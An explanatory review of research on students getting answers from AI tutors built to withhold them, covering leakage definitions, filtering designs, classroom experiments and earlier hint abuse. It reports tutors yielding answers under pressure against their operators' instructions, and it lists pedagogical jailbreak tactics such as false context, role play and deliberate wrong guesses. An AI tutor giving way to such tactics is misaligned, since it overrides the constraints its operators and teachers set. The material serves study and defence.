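# How students get full answers from AI tutors designed to withhold them

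## What an answer-withholding tutor is and what counts as getting round it

An AI tutor is a chatbot that helps a student with schoolwork. Recent ones run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write fluent replies to almost any request. An ordinary chatbot of this kind will usually give a student the solution to an exercise if asked. Many teachers and developers don't want a tutor to do this, so they impose an answer-withholding constraint, which is a rule, however they enforce it, that the tutor should guide a student without stating the full solution. A Socratic tutor replies mainly with guiding questions and does not explain or solve the problem outright. Both are based on scaffolding, a teaching practice in which the teacher gives graduated help, such as hints and smaller steps, and withdraws it as the student becomes able to work alone.

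The argument for withholding answers is that students learn from doing the hard step themselves. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes deciding how much to help as a balancing act, because too little help frustrates students and tempts them to go round the tutor, while too much encourages shallow learning.

By default, a chatbot does not strike this balance. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) graded 14,637 replies that an assistant gave to 203 students on a university AI course. The assistant's only instruction was to be helpful. More than 95% of the replies either explained an approach in detail or solved the task outright. Hints and prompts to think made up just over 2%.

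Suppose a student types in 3x + 7 = 22 and asks for x. An answer-withholding tutor asks what the student could do to both sides to get 3x alone. The student subtracts 7 and writes 3x = 15. The tutor confirms the step and asks how to get from 3x to x. The student divides by 3 and gets 5, and the tutor suggests putting 5 back into the equation to check it. The student has done both operations without the tutor ever writing the solution. But the student could also have ignored the first question and replied that they just want the answer.

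### What counts as leakage

Answer leakage occurs when a tutor discloses the final answer or full solution that its designers meant it to withhold. The example of the impatient student shows why this definition can be hard to apply. If the tutor states that x = 5, the student has nothing left to do. If the student guesses 5 and the tutor confirms it, the number came from the student, but someone who tried 3, 4 and 5 in turn would get the answer without having solved anything. If the tutor does the subtraction itself and leaves only "15 divided by 3", it hasn't stated the answer, but a student who was supposed to learn how to isolate an unknown has only a division left to practise.

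Researchers define a leak differently, and their figures depend on the definition. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) check whether the tutor reveals the final answer. A simple filter flags messages that contain the answer's digits, and a language model then judges whether each flagged message gives the answer away. Their leakage rate is the percentage of conversations with at least one such leak. Under this procedure, the reply that stops at "15 divided by 3" should not count as a leak. A bare "yes, that's right" apparently should not count either, because it contains no digits for the filter to find.

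Other definitions are broader. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether tutors serve different groups of students equally well, requires the tutor to withhold key solution steps as well as the answer. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026), a preprint without peer review, also rules out giving the decisive calculation or narrowing the search so far that the learner no longer constructs the key step. Both definitions would probably rule out doing the subtraction for the student.

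Kadir also makes leakage depend on permission, using five levels of help. At the lowest level, the tutor may only ask for the student's next step. At the next it may set a subgoal (get 3x alone), then state a concept (an equation stays true if both sides change in the same way), then name a procedure and leave the student to carry it out. At the highest level the tutor may give a worked answer, but only if an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy authorises it for that particular problem. A student's claim to be allowed the answer is not enough. The same sentence can therefore be a leak or good teaching, depending on the level of help permitted at the time.

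Judges disagree even when they have a definition. Kadir had three language models rate 599 tutor replies for leakage. At least one model flagged 392 replies (65%), but at least two flagged only 181 (30%). All three models came from the same company, so a more varied panel might have disagreed more. People seem to agree more often, at least with a clear scale. In the study by Lee and colleagues, two of the researchers independently graded 300 replies and agreed on 95% of them. The study's automatic classifier matched the agreed human grades only about three-quarters of the time. It labelled 57 replies as mere explanations when the humans had graded them as solving the task, and made the opposite mistake 9 times, so an automatic count of full solutions may well be too low.

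A student can also get the answer even though no reply contains any part of it. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) scripted a learner who asks for a full worked solution to the same problem with different numbers, presented as practice. For the equation above, that could be 4x + 3 = 27. The tutor shows how to subtract and divide without mentioning 5, and the learner repeats the method on the assigned problem. With two small language models as tutors, this worked in 58% and 100% of attempts, and checking each reply for the final answer changed neither figure. The test covered only 60 arithmetic problems per tutor, and the script assumed that a learner who has seen a method can apply it, which some real students could not do. If a student can, it is debatable whether they have cheated or studied a worked example.

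### Where the constraint can sit

Developers have five places to put the constraint, and they can combine them. The easiest to use is the system prompt, the instructions that the tool's operator gives the model before the student's first message. Muttineni and colleagues used a system prompt of about two lines, which told the model to guide with hints and questions and not to give away final answers. When their scripted learner claimed to be a teacher who needed the answer key, or to want only a check on finished work, the two tutors revealed the answer in 67% and 75% of attempts. Larger models may reveal it less often, but the model reads the system prompt alongside the student's text, and nothing forces it to give the system prompt priority.

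Developers can also train the model to withhold answers. They fine-tune it on example dialogues in which a tutor asks questions and gives hints, or they use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Replies can score higher for withholding the answer and for giving well-judged hints. Training changes what the model tends to write with any prompt, but it does not rule out any particular reply.

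A second check on each reply runs outside the tutor model. In one design that Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested, a judge model reads the tutor's draft, and if the draft contains the answer, another model rewrites it before the student sees it. Kadir's design replaces the draft with a prepared fallback text. The strictest version of Kadir's check reduced the number of replies that most judges flagged from 181 to zero, but it replaced 581 of the 599 drafts with the fallback text, and the judges' helpfulness ratings fell.

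Muttineni and colleagues extend the check over time by recording the values and methods the tutor has already shown each learner and working out which steps the learner could now derive. Their system holds back any reply that would let the learner derive the final answer, or more than half of the steps they have not yet done alone. In the same small test, this cut the success rate of the renumbered practice problem to 8% and 18%.

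The developer can also withhold the solution from the model. Some systems use several cooperating models and limit the information given to the one that talks to the student. Zhao, Knežević and Käser instead gave their tutors the solution so that the tutors could guide students towards it. Withholding the solution is more useful when the model cannot easily find it itself. It would achieve little for 3x + 7 = 22, which a current model can solve.

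The last element is the interface, which is everything the student can click, type into or skip. An open text box lets a student ignore the tutor's question without seeming rude. Neagu and colleagues point out that a human tutor can count on students' reluctance to seem rude. A tool can instead make students follow a sequence. In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) kept German ninth-graders in a tutoring chat until they had sent at least six messages about the task. An interface can also let students bypass the tutoring, for example with a button that shows the solution or a setting that turns the guidance off.

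### How students ask for the answer

The everyday ways of pressing a tutor take no technical skill:

- repetition: making the same request again after a refusal, in the same chat or a new one;
- claimed urgency or distress: pleading a deadline, an exam or exhaustion;
- a deliberate wrong guess: offering a wrong answer so that the tutor will correct it;
- rephrasing or splitting the problem: rewording it, or asking for one step at a time;
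- false context: claiming a role or a situation in which the answer would be in order;
- role play: asking the tutor to act a part to which the rule does not apply.

Such a message is a pedagogical jailbreak if it gets the tutor to solve the problem despite instructions to teach. Zhao, Knežević and Käser turned a similar list into six techniques for simulated students, which are language models that play the student in tests of a tutor.

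A student's wording often doesn't reveal their motive. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for harmful tutoring, gives the example of a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 who asks whether x is 2. A good tutor has the student substitute 2 and see what happens, while a bad one replies that x is 5 and writes out the derivation. The student may have given a wrong answer on purpose to get the right one, or may have made a mistake, but the tutor's error is the same in either case.

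Pressure also builds over a conversation. Hazra and colleagues tested 11 models and report that the average rate of what they call pedagogical harm rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer ones. This measure covers more than leaked answers. The researchers also wrote the longer conversations so that each student message pushed a little harder, so the increase reflects escalation as well as length.

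A model reveals an answer it was told to withhold because its developers trained it to be helpful, which in practice means responding directly to the user's requests. The instruction to withhold answers conflicts with that training each time the student makes a new request.

### Why students ask

Educational psychologists had terms for these requests long before chatbots. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, distinguishes executive from instrumental help-seeking, as she first did in 1981. In executive help-seeking, the student wants someone else to solve the problem or reach the goal for them, and cares more about the product than the process. In instrumental help-seeking, the student asks for the amount and type of help needed to solve the problem alone, such as a hint or an explanation. Nelson-Le Gall thinks some problems call for executive requests, and that the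 harm lies in continuing to rely on more help than one needs.

If the problem is 3x + 7 = 22, asking for x just to hand in the homework is an executive request, and asking why you subtract the 7 first is an instrumental one. The tutor's reply may not match the request, and a student who asks for a small hint can receive the whole solution. Language models typically give complete explanations, which *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) likens to bottom-out hints, the last hints in older tutoring software, which state the answer to a step.

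Not all students press for answers. Abdelghani and colleagues studied 98 ninth-graders and found that, for the average student, about 75% of requests were instrumental and 25% executive. Students who had said beforehand that they wanted only the final solutions made executive requests 46% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. These figures are provisional because a language model classified the requests and the human check of its work is unfinished. The lesson was also presented as practice for an upcoming exam, which probably gave students less reason to want a finished answer than homework due the next morning would.

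### Asking, getting, opting out and leaving

Reports about students and AI tutors often don't distinguish between students asking for the answer, getting it from a tutor instructed to withhold it, using an opt-out that the designers have allowed, and leaving for another tool.

Leakage requires the tutor to disclose the answer, not just the student to ask for it. The shares of executive requests above measure what students wanted, and would be the same if the tutor had refused every time. Neagu and colleagues show a chat from a university self-study platform in which a chatbot instructed to guide the student did so steadily, until the student demanded the answer and received it.

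Whether such a disclosure breaks a rule depends on the tutor's instructions. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) describes two tutors from one biochemistry course. One would give answers when pressed, while continuing to ask questions. The other was instructed to reply only with guiding questions until the student had shown understanding. An answer given after a blunt demand is therefore a leak only if it comes from the second tutor. In the course that Lee and colleagues studied, more than half of the replies were full solutions, but none was a leak because nobody had told the assistant to withhold anything.

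A student who opts out, by clicking a button for the solution or turning off a guided mode, is also using the tool as designed, even if a teacher disapproves. Permission to get the full answer can also depend on the student's progress. The SHAPE benchmark, for example, bases the switch from teaching to solving on what the student has mastered.

Leaving is the hardest of the four to observe, because in the tutor's records a student who pastes the equation into an ordinary chatbot looks much like one who has understood and closed the window. Muttineni and colleagues explicitly exclude learners who copy the answer from elsewhere, and any measure that relies on a tutor's own conversations will miss them. A tutor could therefore have a leakage rate of zero even if most of the class got the answer from another website.

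## Hint abuse in tutoring software before chatbots

Students found ways to get answers out of teaching software long before it could hold a conversation. In *Gaming the System*, a retrospective on research into the problem, Baker traces the first report to 1973, when computers delivered lessons by teletype, a kind of remote-controlled typewriter. Most of the later evidence comes from intelligent tutoring systems, which follow a student's work on a problem and give feedback on each step. These programs had no language model. Their designers decided in advance what counted as a correct step and what help the student could get with it.

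### How the tutors gave help

The most important system here is the Cognitive Tutor, a family of mathematics programs from Carnegie Mellon University. About 5% of American middle and high schools were using it for algebra or geometry when Baker, Corbett and colleagues published *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004). In the geometry version, each problem had several empty text fields, one for each step.

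A student who was stuck on a step could ask for hints one at a time, and they came in a fixed order from general to specific. Suppose a student has to find the third angle of a triangle whose other two are 50 and 60 degrees. The first hint might say that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the second might suggest subtracting the two known angles from 180, and the last might say to enter 70. With the last hint, called the bottom-out hint, the student only had to type in the answer, according to Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*.

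Designers had earlier tried giving students the answer on demand, but students overused this option, which was one reason for introducing several levels of help. The designers kept the answer at the end of the sequence so that a student who couldn't do a step could still get past it.

### Clicking through and guessing

Students exploited this design by pressing the hint button repeatedly until the answer appeared. *Clicking through hints*, a glossary entry from LearnLab, a learning-science research centre in Pittsburgh, describes students who click so fast that they have no time to read anything before the last hint. Students also guessed systematically, for example by entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or ticking every box in a multiple-choice question, until the tutor marked something correct.

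Researchers had separate names for these habits, such as "hint abuse", until Baker and colleagues grouped them as "gaming the system". They defined this as getting correct answers and advancing through the curriculum by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help, without thinking about the material. They distinguished it from cheating, which breaks a rule. A student who clicked the hint button four times to reach the answer had used it in a way open to any student.

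In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger reported from the logs of a geometry tutor that students tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint, then concentrate on the most specific one and ignore the more general ones. Baker credits that study with the first evidence linking help abuse to poorer learning. According to LearnLab's *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren*, a 2006 paper by Aleven and colleagues found that 30% of students' actions were help requests made too quickly for the student to have read the previous hint. The figure doesn't measure the share of steps on which students went straight to the answer, which was probably lower because someone who clicks through four hints produces several such actions on a single step.

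Estimates of how many students game tutoring software vary by system. *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) puts the share who do so at least some of the time at 10% to 40%.

### What the classroom observers saw

Baker and colleagues studied whether gaming harmed learning more than other ways of wasting time in class. Seventy students aged about 12 to 14, from five classrooms at two suburban schools, spent two class periods on a Cognitive Tutor lesson about scatterplots. They took a test just before using the tutor and another afterwards.

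Two observers watched the students in an order fixed before each class, so that dramatic behaviour would not draw their attention. They looked at each student for 20 seconds at a time, out of the corner of the eye, and put what they saw into one of six categories, such as working, chatting off topic, doing nothing or gaming. Gaming meant several rapid wrong answers or help requests within the 20 seconds. They made 563 observations in all, about eight per student.

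Students spent 3% of the time gaming the software, and the observers saw 24% of them do it at least once. They spent 11% of the time in off-topic conversation, but gaming was the only off-task behaviour that had a statistically significant correlation with scores on the second test, at −0.38. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect negative linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Scores on the first test had a correlation of 0.32 with scores on the second. After the researchers controlled for first-test scores and general achievement, the correlation between gaming and second-test scores was still −0.34.

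Students who gamed often knew very little to begin with, which might explain their low scores. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with students who had started equally low but whom the observers never saw gaming.

| Group | Students | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming in more than 10% of observations | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |
| Never seen gaming, and at most 17% on the first test | 24 | 7% | 68% |

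The gap between 44% and 68% is large, but with just eight students in the gaming group it was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Observers also recorded gaming only about 17 times (3% of 563 observations) and saw 17 different students doing it, so they seem to have caught most of these students only once. With about eight observations per student, a single sighting could put someone in the frequent group. The study is good evidence that gaming and poor learning occurred together in these classrooms, but weaker evidence of how much the gaming itself reduced learning.

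Boredom does not seem to explain the gaming. The eight frequent gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour (15%) as students who never gamed (14%), and students who gamed more also talked more to the teacher and classmates about the subject. Baker and colleagues offer two explanations. These students may have cared about finishing rather than learning, which is close to executive help-seeking. Or they may have gamed on the steps they found hardest, because earlier failures had convinced them they weren't capable of doing those steps. If so, a few seconds of gaming could do more harm than several minutes of off-task conversation, because a student who stops talking still has to do the step. Baker and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

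### Attempts to stop it

The earliest countermeasures made the answer harder to reach. Designers put it behind several levels of hints, omitted the bottom-out hint from some lessons, and in others added a delay before each further hint to encourage students to read the current one. Baker and colleagues judged in 2004 that nobody had conclusively shown what these changes achieved. Students can wait out a delay without reading, and those who are really stuck can't get the answer they need from a lesson with no bottom-out hint.

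Students who kept guessing long enough could reach the next lesson without learning the current one, even under mastery learning, a rule that lets students advance only once they have shown the relevant skills. The tutor judged skills by the steps a student got right on the first attempt, so finding an answer by trying 1, 2, 3 and 4 earned no progress. But the tutor eventually ran out of new problems and repeated old ones, and teachers reported moving students on so that they wouldn't fall too far behind the class.

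Another approach was to discourage students from asking for help. In *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, Murray and VanLehn (2005) used a tutor that offered help unprompted and dissuaded some students from requesting more unless they really needed it. Those students asked much less often. Students who asked for less help also scored higher afterwards, but this could be because stronger students need less help. The more useful comparison is among students who started with low scores, and in that group the dissuaded students gained only marginally more than the others.

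Baker and colleagues argued against restricting all students. Most students didn't game, and many with little prior knowledge made good use of hints, so a general restriction could harm the majority to stop a few. They also expected an arms race, in which students would find new ways to game each redesigned tutor. They proposed a detector instead, a program that recognises gaming from a student's actions as it happens, so the tutor can respond to that student alone. In a companion paper the same year, three of the four researchers showed that they could train such a detector and check its predictions.

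In 2006, Baker and a larger team tested a response to detected gaming. Their tutor gave gaming students extra exercises on the material they had skipped, while an animated character showed displeasure. They reported that students gamed less, and that those who received many of the exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually did. Baker later described such interventions as active and often disruptive. His group then studied the lessons themselves, recorded 79 ways they could differ, and found a cluster of features that predicted much of the variation in gaming. They then began an experiment with a tutor redesigned to remove those features.

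In the classrooms Baker observed, students who were told to stop gaming typically started again once the teacher walked away, although he recalls a colleague whose students stopped in the laboratory as soon as she asked them to. Baker and colleagues also point out that preventing gaming might not improve learning if gaming is only a symptom of how a student approaches the work.

### Students who learned from the last hint

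Shih and colleagues questioned the assumption behind all these measures that a student who skips to the answer learns nothing from it. Research on worked examples shows that students can learn a great deal from a finished solution if they explain to themselves why it works, and in a tutor without worked examples, the quickest way to get one was to click through to the bottom-out hint. On this view, learning depends on what the student does after seeing the solution.

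Shih and colleagues could not observe thinking, so they estimated it from response times in the logs of a geometry tutor. Their estimate for each student amounts to:

thinking time = (A − B) + (C − D)

A is the time from the bottom-out hint to the correct answer, and B is the time needed just to type an answer, which the researchers took from the student's fastest entry. A − B therefore covers thinking before the answer. C is the time the student takes over the next action, and D is the usual time for an action that follows a step done without a bottom-out hint. Any excess of C over D counts as reflection on the hint. A student who takes 9 seconds to enter the answer, needs 1 second to type, and then spends 12 seconds on the next action when 10 is usual has thought about the hint for (9 − 1) + (12 − 10) = 10 seconds. The researchers used each student's median for every time except typing,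 so that one long distraction would not distort the result.

Among 18 students using the ordinary tutor, this estimate had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain, compared with 0.23 for total time on task. A second group of 19 students also had to name the theorem behind each correct answer. The time they spent on that step, a more direct measure of reflection, had a correlation of 0.41 with learning gain. Thinking time had no real relationship with the score on the first test in either group, so the students who paused over the hint were not just those who already knew more.

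These groups are small, and careful students may pause over hints and also learn more for other reasons. Having to name a theorem also didn't make students, on average, spend longer thinking about bottom-out hints. Still, the result fits LearnLab's description of clicking through, in which students skip the early hints but typically study the last one for some time before using it. It doesn't contradict the classroom study either, because an observer who saw four quick clicks would have recorded gaming even if the student spent the next half minute working out why the answer was 70. A count of how often students reach the answer therefore includes both those who copied it and those who studied it.

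### What carries over to chatbots

Neagu and colleagues treat hint abuse and systematic guessing as earlier forms of executive help-seeking, which students now pursue by prompting a chatbot repeatedly. Both habits work in a chat much as they did in the older software. The warning about symptoms also applies, because students don't necessarily learn anything just because a chatbot withholds the answer.

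A Cognitive Tutor was designed to release the answer after a set number of clicks, so a student who reached the bottom-out hint had not caused answer leakage. Students could not talk the program into releasing it sooner, for example by pleading a deadline. If the designers left out the last hint or put a delay before it, the restriction held for everyone. An instruction in a chatbot's system prompt is weaker because the student's own words also influence each reply. Hazra and colleagues caution that most findings on gaming come from systems with a limited range of outputs, whereas a chatbot's replies are open-ended.

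A chatbot can also write out the whole solution in one reply, whereas a bottom-out hint gave away only one step and the student had to repeat the process for the next. This makes the old signs of gaming less useful. Observers looked for bursts of rapid clicks or wrong answers, which a student doesn't produce by asking once for the full solution.

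## A school mathematics experiment with and without answer-withholding

The classroom studies of the Cognitive Tutor compared students who gamed the software with students who didn't, so they couldn't show whether easy answers had caused the poorer learning. To test that, researchers have to decide at random who can get the answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with one instructed to give hints, and some with no chatbot. The 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, has the same main results as the journal abstract and includes the prompts for both chatbots and an analysis of the students' messages.

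### The sessions and the three groups

The experiment ran in the autumn of 2023 in about fifty ninth-, tenth- and eleventh-grade classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. The teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so a student who had really solved the practice problem should have known what to do. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, and the researchers hired outside graders to mark them.

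The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups. Their main analysis left out honours classes, which the school doesn't fill at random, and students who hadn't completed an initial survey. Of the remaining 839 students, 320 had no chatbot, 242 had the ordinary one and 277 had the tutor.

During practice, the group without a chatbot used course notes and the textbook. The other two groups also had laptops that opened directly to the chat, and a teacher and a staff member made sure nobody opened another website. A student who couldn't get an answer from the tutor therefore couldn't paste the problem into a different chatbot, as they could have at home.

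### The two prompts

Both chatbots used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and had the same chat window, but their system prompts differed. The short prompt for the ordinary version, GPT Base, contained the practice problem and directions to tutor the student through it and follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for the answer would therefore usually get it.

The prompt for the other version, GPT Tutor, was much longer. In one eleventh-grade problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, so the answer has the form 2x − 3y + c = 0, and substituting the point gives c = 13. The prompt contained the finished equation, a four-step solution, and teachers' notes on how to respond to particular students. For example, if a student had reached 2x − 3y + c = 0, the tutor should say that this was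 right but that they still had to find c.

The prompt also required the tutor to ask for the student's work so far and hold back help until it had seen some. The tutor should begin with as little information as possible and give more if the student still struggled. A hint could include the next step, but the tutor should never give the full solution, and it should ignore requests to role play or override its instructions. But if a student proposed an answer, the tutor should say whether it was correct.

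The answer-withholding constraint was therefore only a system prompt, with no second check on the replies. It was also fairly permissive. A hint that supplied the decisive next step would count as a leak under the broader definitions of answer leakage, and the rule about confirming answers left room for guessing.

### Practice and exam scores

Bastani and colleagues estimated the effect of each chatbot after adjusting for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions. Adding their estimates to the average scores of the group without a chatbot gives these results, in points out of 100:

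| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Edutopia's *AI Tutors Can Work* (2025), an article for teachers, reported that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse on the exam. Both figures match the paper, but they are percentage changes from low scores. The 17% drop is 5.4 points out of 100, and given the margin of error, the true loss could be from about 1 to 10 points.

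GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its students did no better on the exam than students who had used only notes and a textbook. The 0.4-point difference is well within the margin of error. The tutor seems to have prevented the harm seen with GPT Base, but there is no sign that it helped students learn more. Students misjudged these effects. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

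### What students asked for

Edutopia also reported that students asked for the answer in a third of their interactions with the ordinary chatbot. The paper's figure is 31%, but it covers only each student's first message about each problem. Many other students began by pasting in the problem, which in practice is often a request for a solution. Depending on the session, direct requests for the answer made up 25% to 36% of first messages, and pasted problems made up another 24% to 38%. Students therefore probably wanted the chatbot to do the problem more than a third of the time.

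In the first session, only 6% of first messages from students with GPT Tutor asked outright for the answer, and such requests were never among the three most common types in later sessions. Pasted problems fell from 31% of first messages in the first session to 13% in the fourth. By then students more often proposed an answer (24%) or asked for help working out how to solve the problem (22%). They also sent more messages per problem than students with GPT Base and spent about two minutes longer in the chat each session.

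Bastani and colleagues conclude that students learned to use the tutor more constructively. They may well be right, but their categories leave some doubt. They label the common request for help a "template", which suggests that students may have used ready-made wording. If so, the wording reveals little about what they wanted. A message that proposes an answer could also come from a student who has finished the problem or from one who is guessing.

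First messages also don't show what students did when they got stuck, so the researchers checked whether each student had pasted a problem or asked for the answer at any point in a session. Almost all students using GPT Base had done at least one of these. Substantially more students using GPT Tutor had done neither, but apparently no more than about half in any session.

The paper doesn't report how often GPT Tutor gave students the answer. Bastani and colleagues stored every reply, but they say only that GPT-4 would typically avoid giving the solution, and illustrate this with a hypothetical exchange. To measure GPT Base's accuracy, they asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems and classified the replies by hand. The same test on GPT Tutor would have shown how often it revealed the answer in response to the simplest request, though not to repeated ones.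 The leakage rate can't be inferred from the high practice scores, since students could have earned them through good hints, confirmed guesses or leaked answers.

### Copying, wrong answers and the missing comparison

GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%. Students who used it might therefore have done badly on the exam because they learned wrong methods from it, rather than because they copied.

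Bastani and colleagues think copying is the better explanation. On problems where GPT Base often used a wrong method, students using it scored lower in practice, but the researchers found no evidence of further harm on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, although students should have found them easier to spot. Both results suggest that many students copied the answer without following the working.

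This doesn't show that withholding the answer protected the students with GPT Tutor, because their tutor also had correct solutions and teachers' notes, and it asked to see their work. By the researchers' estimates for individual problems, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always got right, compared with 34 for GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's large lead in practice scores therefore seems to come mainly from having the correct solutions.

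Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the exam results. On the same kind of problem, the two groups' estimated exam scores still differ by 6.4 points, compared with 5 points overall. These estimates are imprecise, but they are no evidence that correct answers would have made copying harmless. The experiment can't separate the effect of refusing to give a solution from the effects of the hints' quality or of demanding to see some work first. A tutor that refused and then gave useless hints might have done no better than GPT Base.

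### Trials with newer models

GPT-4's errors also date the experiment, because current models would get nearly all of these problems right. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) avoided wrong answers by giving GPT-5 the solution to each problem in advance. They recruited people online in the United States to solve fraction problems, some with this assistant and some without, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments (585 people analyzed), those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. So correct answers can also lower later unaided performance, at least in a session of about 15 minutes where pay didn't depend on accuracy.

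Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said mainly to get answers, and 27% said for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well on a test at the start, but those who sought answers solved 65% of the final problems alone, compared with 76% for those who sought hints or clarification. However, people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have been less willing to make an effort anyway.

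Ordinary chatbots don't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Half of the sessions allowed AI and half banned it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. One likely reason this differs from the Turkish result is that a mathematics practice problem has an answer to copy, whereas these students mostly used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Only 9% of users left the work entirely to the chatbot. These students' essays were rated much higher at the time, but the advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote without AI. This group probably had fewer than ten students, so it is weak evidence by itself.

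Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor. Later test scores rose in four of them. In a fifth, a scaffolded tutor produced about the same gains in knowledge as ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores, so asking for fewer answers does not necessarily lead students to learn more.

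Google's guided tools have also done well in two trials, though neither compared a tutor that withholds answers with one that gives them. Contractor and Reyes report that in Sierra Leone, classes that used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks outscored classes with standard teaching by 0.26 standard deviations. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial that compared Google's LearnLM model, supervised by human tutors, with human tutors working alone.

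Few studies count answer requests, and the counts vary a lot with how researchers define a request. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), 24% of students' requests to a mathematics chatbot sought the answer and another 22% asked it to verify something. Students also asked for answers somewhat more often than they had said they would. Verification requests matter here because a tutor like GPT Tutor would often grant them while refusing to give the answer.

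Like one of the two biochemistry tutors that Kobler and colleagues describe, the university proof tutor in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) is allowed to give answers on request, but it doesn't solve a homework question that a student simply pastes in. In the Turkish experiment, such a tutor would have withheld answers from students who pasted in problems but not from those who asked for the answer outright.

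No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of withholding answers yet. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) proposes one with three groups. One group would use a chatbot that gives answers, another would use a chatbot that gives hints without answers, and the third would use a tool that gives feedback on students' own attempts at a proof. All three tools would use the same model and course material where possible, and students would later solve problems without AI. Researchers would also have to count how often the hint-giving chatbot revealed the answer, because if its students learned no more than the others, withholding might not help, or the chatbot might not have withheld much.

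## Programming-course assistants that filter out code

The tutor in the Turkish experiment relied only on its system prompt to withhold answers. Some university programming courses have added software that checks students' questions or changes what students see. This is possible partly because code is easier to recognise than a mathematical answer. Chatbots normally put several lines of code in a code block, with a standard marker at each end, so a simple program can find it.

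Instructions alone had not worked well with the models of the time. *CodeHelp* (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 150 help requests from beginners. About 99% of its replies contained code, and the researchers who ran the test complained that it gave solutions even when they asked it not to.

### How CodeHelp handles a question

Liffiton and colleagues built CodeHelp and tried it in the spring of 2023 in an introductory computer and data science course that one of them taught. Students fill in a form with fields for the programming language, the relevant code, any error message, and their question. The code and error fields are optional, so a student can paste in the assignment as the question.

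CodeHelp then sends the form to a language model with two prompts. One is a sufficiency check, in which the model either summarises the request or asks for critical information that is missing. If it asks for more information, the student sees that request along with an answer to the original question, labelled as an attempt, because the designers didn't want a mistaken check to leave anyone without help.

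The other prompt, which produces the main reply, tells the model to explain the problem and the concepts behind it, but not to write example code or correct the student's code. CodeHelp also adds a request for no example code to the student's question. The model writes two replies, and the software keeps the one that better avoids code blocks and any terms the instructor has banned. An instructor might ban sum() so that students practise adding up a list with a loop.

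If the chosen reply still contains a code block, the system uses a third prompt to have another model rewrite the reply without it, because deleting the block alone could leave text that refers to missing code. Liffiton and colleagues tried two models for this step. The cheaper one was unreliable, but the other succeeded in nearly all cases. The whole process cost about a fifth of a cent per question. The rewriting step is an early version of the one that Zhao, Knežević and Käser later tested.

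CodeHelp also treats each question separately instead of holding a conversation, because its designers expected the model to become less reliable over a longer exchange. Students therefore can't weaken its restrictions through repeated requests in one chat, but they can reword a question and submit it again.

### Pseudo-code, highlighted errors and instructions

*CodeAid* (Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that writes the solution but doesn't show it. Students used it for a semester in a second-year C programming course. They chose from five functions, including general questions and help with writing or fixing code.

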